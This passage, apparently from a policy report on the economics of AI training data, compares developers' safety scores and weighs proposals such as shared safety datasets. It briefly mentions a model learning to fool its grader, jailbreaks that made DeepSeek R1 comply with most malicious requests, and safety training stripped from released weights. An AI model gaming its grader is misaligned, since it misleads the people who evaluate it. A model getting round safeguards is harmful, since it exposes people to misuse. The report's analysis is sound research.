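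Political restrictions may limit this cost sharing. 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026) reports that Congressman Michael McCaul wants vendors to choose between American government contracts and Chinese customers on a Pentagon list. Dagher proposes an executive order that would bar sales to listed Chinese developers and require vendors to check who their other customers are. China's commerce ministry is reportedly considering limits on sending training data abroad. Whatever the security case for such rules, they would leave fewer buyers to share the fixed cost of each dataset, so the remaining buyers would pay more.

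Newcomers can use Common Crawl, the open collections described earlier and the public post-training sets behind Tülu 3 for free, just as Google can. Any developer may also scrape the web where scraping is lawful. But access to the open web is less equal than it was, because when a publisher blocks unknown crawlers and licenses its archive to OpenAI, only some firms can afford text that used to be free.

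### What a few large buyers do to prices

Makers of foundation models supplied 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, yet its gross margin rose over the same period. Economists would expect so few buyers to push prices down, since losing one would take away a large part of a vendor's income, and some vendors surely do give large customers better terms. But 虎嗅 describes buyers bidding for scarce material. The founder of a profitable Chinese app company asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, and the friend suggested that he sell his users' behaviour data instead. The prices that DeepSeek and others offered tempted him.

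These observations are consistent if developers compete hard for data that nobody else has and bargain hard over routine work. A small developer would then pay ordinary prices for routine comparisons but be outbid for exclusive data.

Large buyers also cover costs that would otherwise fall on smaller ones. Suppose a vendor spends $10 million on shared costs, such as recruiting experts and building software, and recovers it from customers in proportion to their spending. With Mercor's mix of customers, those that don't build foundation models would cover $0.9 million. If the model makers took all their work in-house, the remaining customers would have to cover the full $10 million, eleven times as much, or the vendor would have to shrink. 茄子 names in-house work by the big laboratories as a risk to Mercor's growth. Mercor expects foundation-model makers to supply less than a third of its revenue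 by 2030.

No vendor publishes prices by size of customer, so it isn't possible to say whether small developers on balance gain or lose from this.

### Do poorer developers do less safety work?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, and seven outside experts graded nine companies. Each company's overall score is an average across six areas, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.0 (an A).

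| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

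Differences in budget don't seem to explain most of the spread in these scores. The top three companies have enormous budgets and the bottom two don't, but Meta, Alibaba and xAI also have plenty of money, and they average 0.95, compared with 2.32 for the top three. The three smaller companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, average 0.56. The gap between the leaders and their wealthy rivals is therefore more than three times the gap between those rivals and the smaller companies. Z.ai, whose total expenses for the first half of 2025 were $312 million, scores as well as Alibaba and better than xAI.

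The column for current harms is the most relevant to data because it includes four sets of benchmarks that test how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta in this column, and the reviewers thought Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than expected. The column also covers privacy, watermarks, safety incidents and military contracts, so its scores reflect much more than training.

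Most of the other indicators cost little to satisfy. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy, or the instructions it gives its chatbot, without hiring annotators. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no full published safety framework, and writing one takes some staff time and a willingness to make commitments. No indicator measures how much a developer spends on human feedback. The index therefore can't show directly that poorer firms buy less safety data. It shows only that low marks have many causes besides a lack of money.

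The Future of Life Institute's comparison of nine companies has other limits. The institute's staff relied mostly on public documents, so they could not easily distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and one indicator gives companies credit for answering it. Nine companies are also too few for a statistical test.

Tests have also found weak safeguards in some open-weight developers' models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Government testers later found Kimi K3's safeguards similarly unreliable against requests for exploits. An American agency has its own interests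 when comparing Chinese and American models, but those interests are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one it reported for DeepSeek.

### Money, incentives or skill?

A lack of money is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek evidently has a budget for data, since it is one of the companies whose prices for behaviour data tempted the app founder. Running O'Brien and colleagues' filter over DeepSeek-V3's whole corpus would have cost only about $155,000. The earlier example of 100,000 comparisons, with three people and a reviewer checking the hardest 6%, came to $107,900. That is about 0.1% of revenue for the firm earning $100 million, the same share as the $50 million dataset for the firm earning $50 billion. The data alone is therefore affordable, although a full safety programme also needs specialist testers, staff and computing, which would cost much more.

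Incentives explain more than data costs do. Others can strip post-training safeguards from a model with released weights in a few hundred training steps, so its developer gets less for its money from refusal data than a company that keeps its model private. Customers pay for better programming and notice immediately if it gets worse, but few would notice a missing safeguard against a misuse they never attempt. Some developers also hold attitudes that free human data would not change. Z.ai, in the reviewers' judgment, defers to government guidance, and Mistral's leaders tend to play down extreme risks.

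Even the leading firms respond to competition this way. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds, and that some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. These firms can all afford the data, but they worry about losing ground to a rival that doesn't pause.

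Moonshot cut security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights, which makes it hard to generalize about open-weight developers.

Skill also matters, though it is harder to separate from money. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier prefer to buy examples for their models to imitate, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Others said that finding experts is easy compared with managing them and checking their work. A small team could buy the same safety rubrics as Anthropic and still train a model that learns to fool the grader. Cheaper data wouldn't help that team much, but a published training recipe or an experienced engineer might.

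### What the authorities have found

Competition authorities have mostly worried about computing, talent and partnerships rather than data. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023), found that developers had trained largely on public data, and warned that newcomers would struggle if proprietary data became necessary. That warning has become more relevant since then, because developers have spent heavily on expert data and publishers have begun to sell exclusive access. In an April 2024 update, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

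Its later work on Google's search engine deals more specifically with text. In January 2026 it proposed that publishers should be able to keep their pages out of Google's AI features without leaving its search results. A publisher can block a start-up's crawler with little harm to itself, but it can hardly risk disappearing from Google's search results. This gives Google a bargaining position that a newcomer could not buy.

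Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote in *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns* (2023) that large stores of data can help incumbents keep newcomers out, especially in specialised fields such as health care and finance. A longer FTC staff report in January 2025 studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The main concerns it raised were access to computing and engineers, the cost of switching partners, and the sensitive information that a cloud company can learn from the developer it funds. Scale's customers similarly feared that Meta would learn sensitive information about them.

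The US Copyright Office's May 2025 report suggests considering extended collective licensing if voluntary licensing fails for a particular kind of work. Under this system, an organisation can license a whole class of works, including those by authors who never joined it, unless those authors opt out.

These authorities were examining competition and copyright, and did not examine whether the price of data leads poorer developers to neglect safety.

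### Ways to spread the cost

Public data commons would do the most to help new firms enter the field. Kandpal and Raffel recommend expanding collections of openly licensed text, and point to historical documents and recorded speech that nobody has yet collected. A government or foundation could pay for the work once and let everyone use the result. But a commons would also make careless development cheaper, and it would do little to reduce the cost of the expert demonstrations and RL environments that developers now pay most for.

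Shared safety datasets would much more directly address the problem of developers skipping safety training. A pool of refusals, honest answers and well-tested rubrics would let a small developer do decent safety training while spending almost nothing on data. Large developers would lose little by contributing, since their customers don't choose them for this data, and they would gain if the pool prevented a rival's accident that would have led to regulation of the whole industry. Dagher's proposed export rule would exempt datasets open to the general public, so even Chinese laboratories could use such a pool.

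Some of the most valuable examples in a shared data pool are dangerous to publish. A dataset that trains a model to refuse specific questions about viruses also shows people who want to misuse viruses which questions to ask. The pool's managers would have to restrict those examples to vetted developers, which might exclude the little-known companies that need them most. Even a free dataset also has to compete with data that raises sales for a place in the training run.

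Collective and compulsory licences can turn a fixed cost into one that grows with revenue. If developers paid 2% of revenue into a common fund, a firm earning $50 billion would pay $1 billion and one earning $100 million would pay $2 million. Kandpal and Raffel favour royalties for this reason, and because writers would share in a model's success. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory scheme with revenue-based royalties.

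Dividing the money fairly would be difficult. Most web pages don't identify their authors in a form that software can read, and methods for estimating how much each text contributed to a model are too slow or too inaccurate to base payments on. A compulsory licence also takes away authors' right to refuse, which for some is a worse drawback. A fee based on revenue collects nothing from a developer that gives its model away, even if many companies profit from using it.

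These payments to authors would not make a model safer. They matter for safety only because a badly designed scheme that charges flat fees could drive out small, careful developers.

If the law requires every developer to test for dangerous abilities and publish its safety plans, none can undercut the others by skipping that work. There is some evidence that such requirements work. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, although it adds that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. xAI is the most telling example because it has otherwise shown little interest in safety.

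Compliance is a fixed cost too. If meeting the rules costs $2 million a year, the large firm spends 0.004% of its revenue and the small one spends 2%. Legislators can exempt small firms. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and incident reports only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). But revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a developer that gives away a powerful model may earn very little. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover that developer, and a shared set of tests and safety data would lower its compliance costs.
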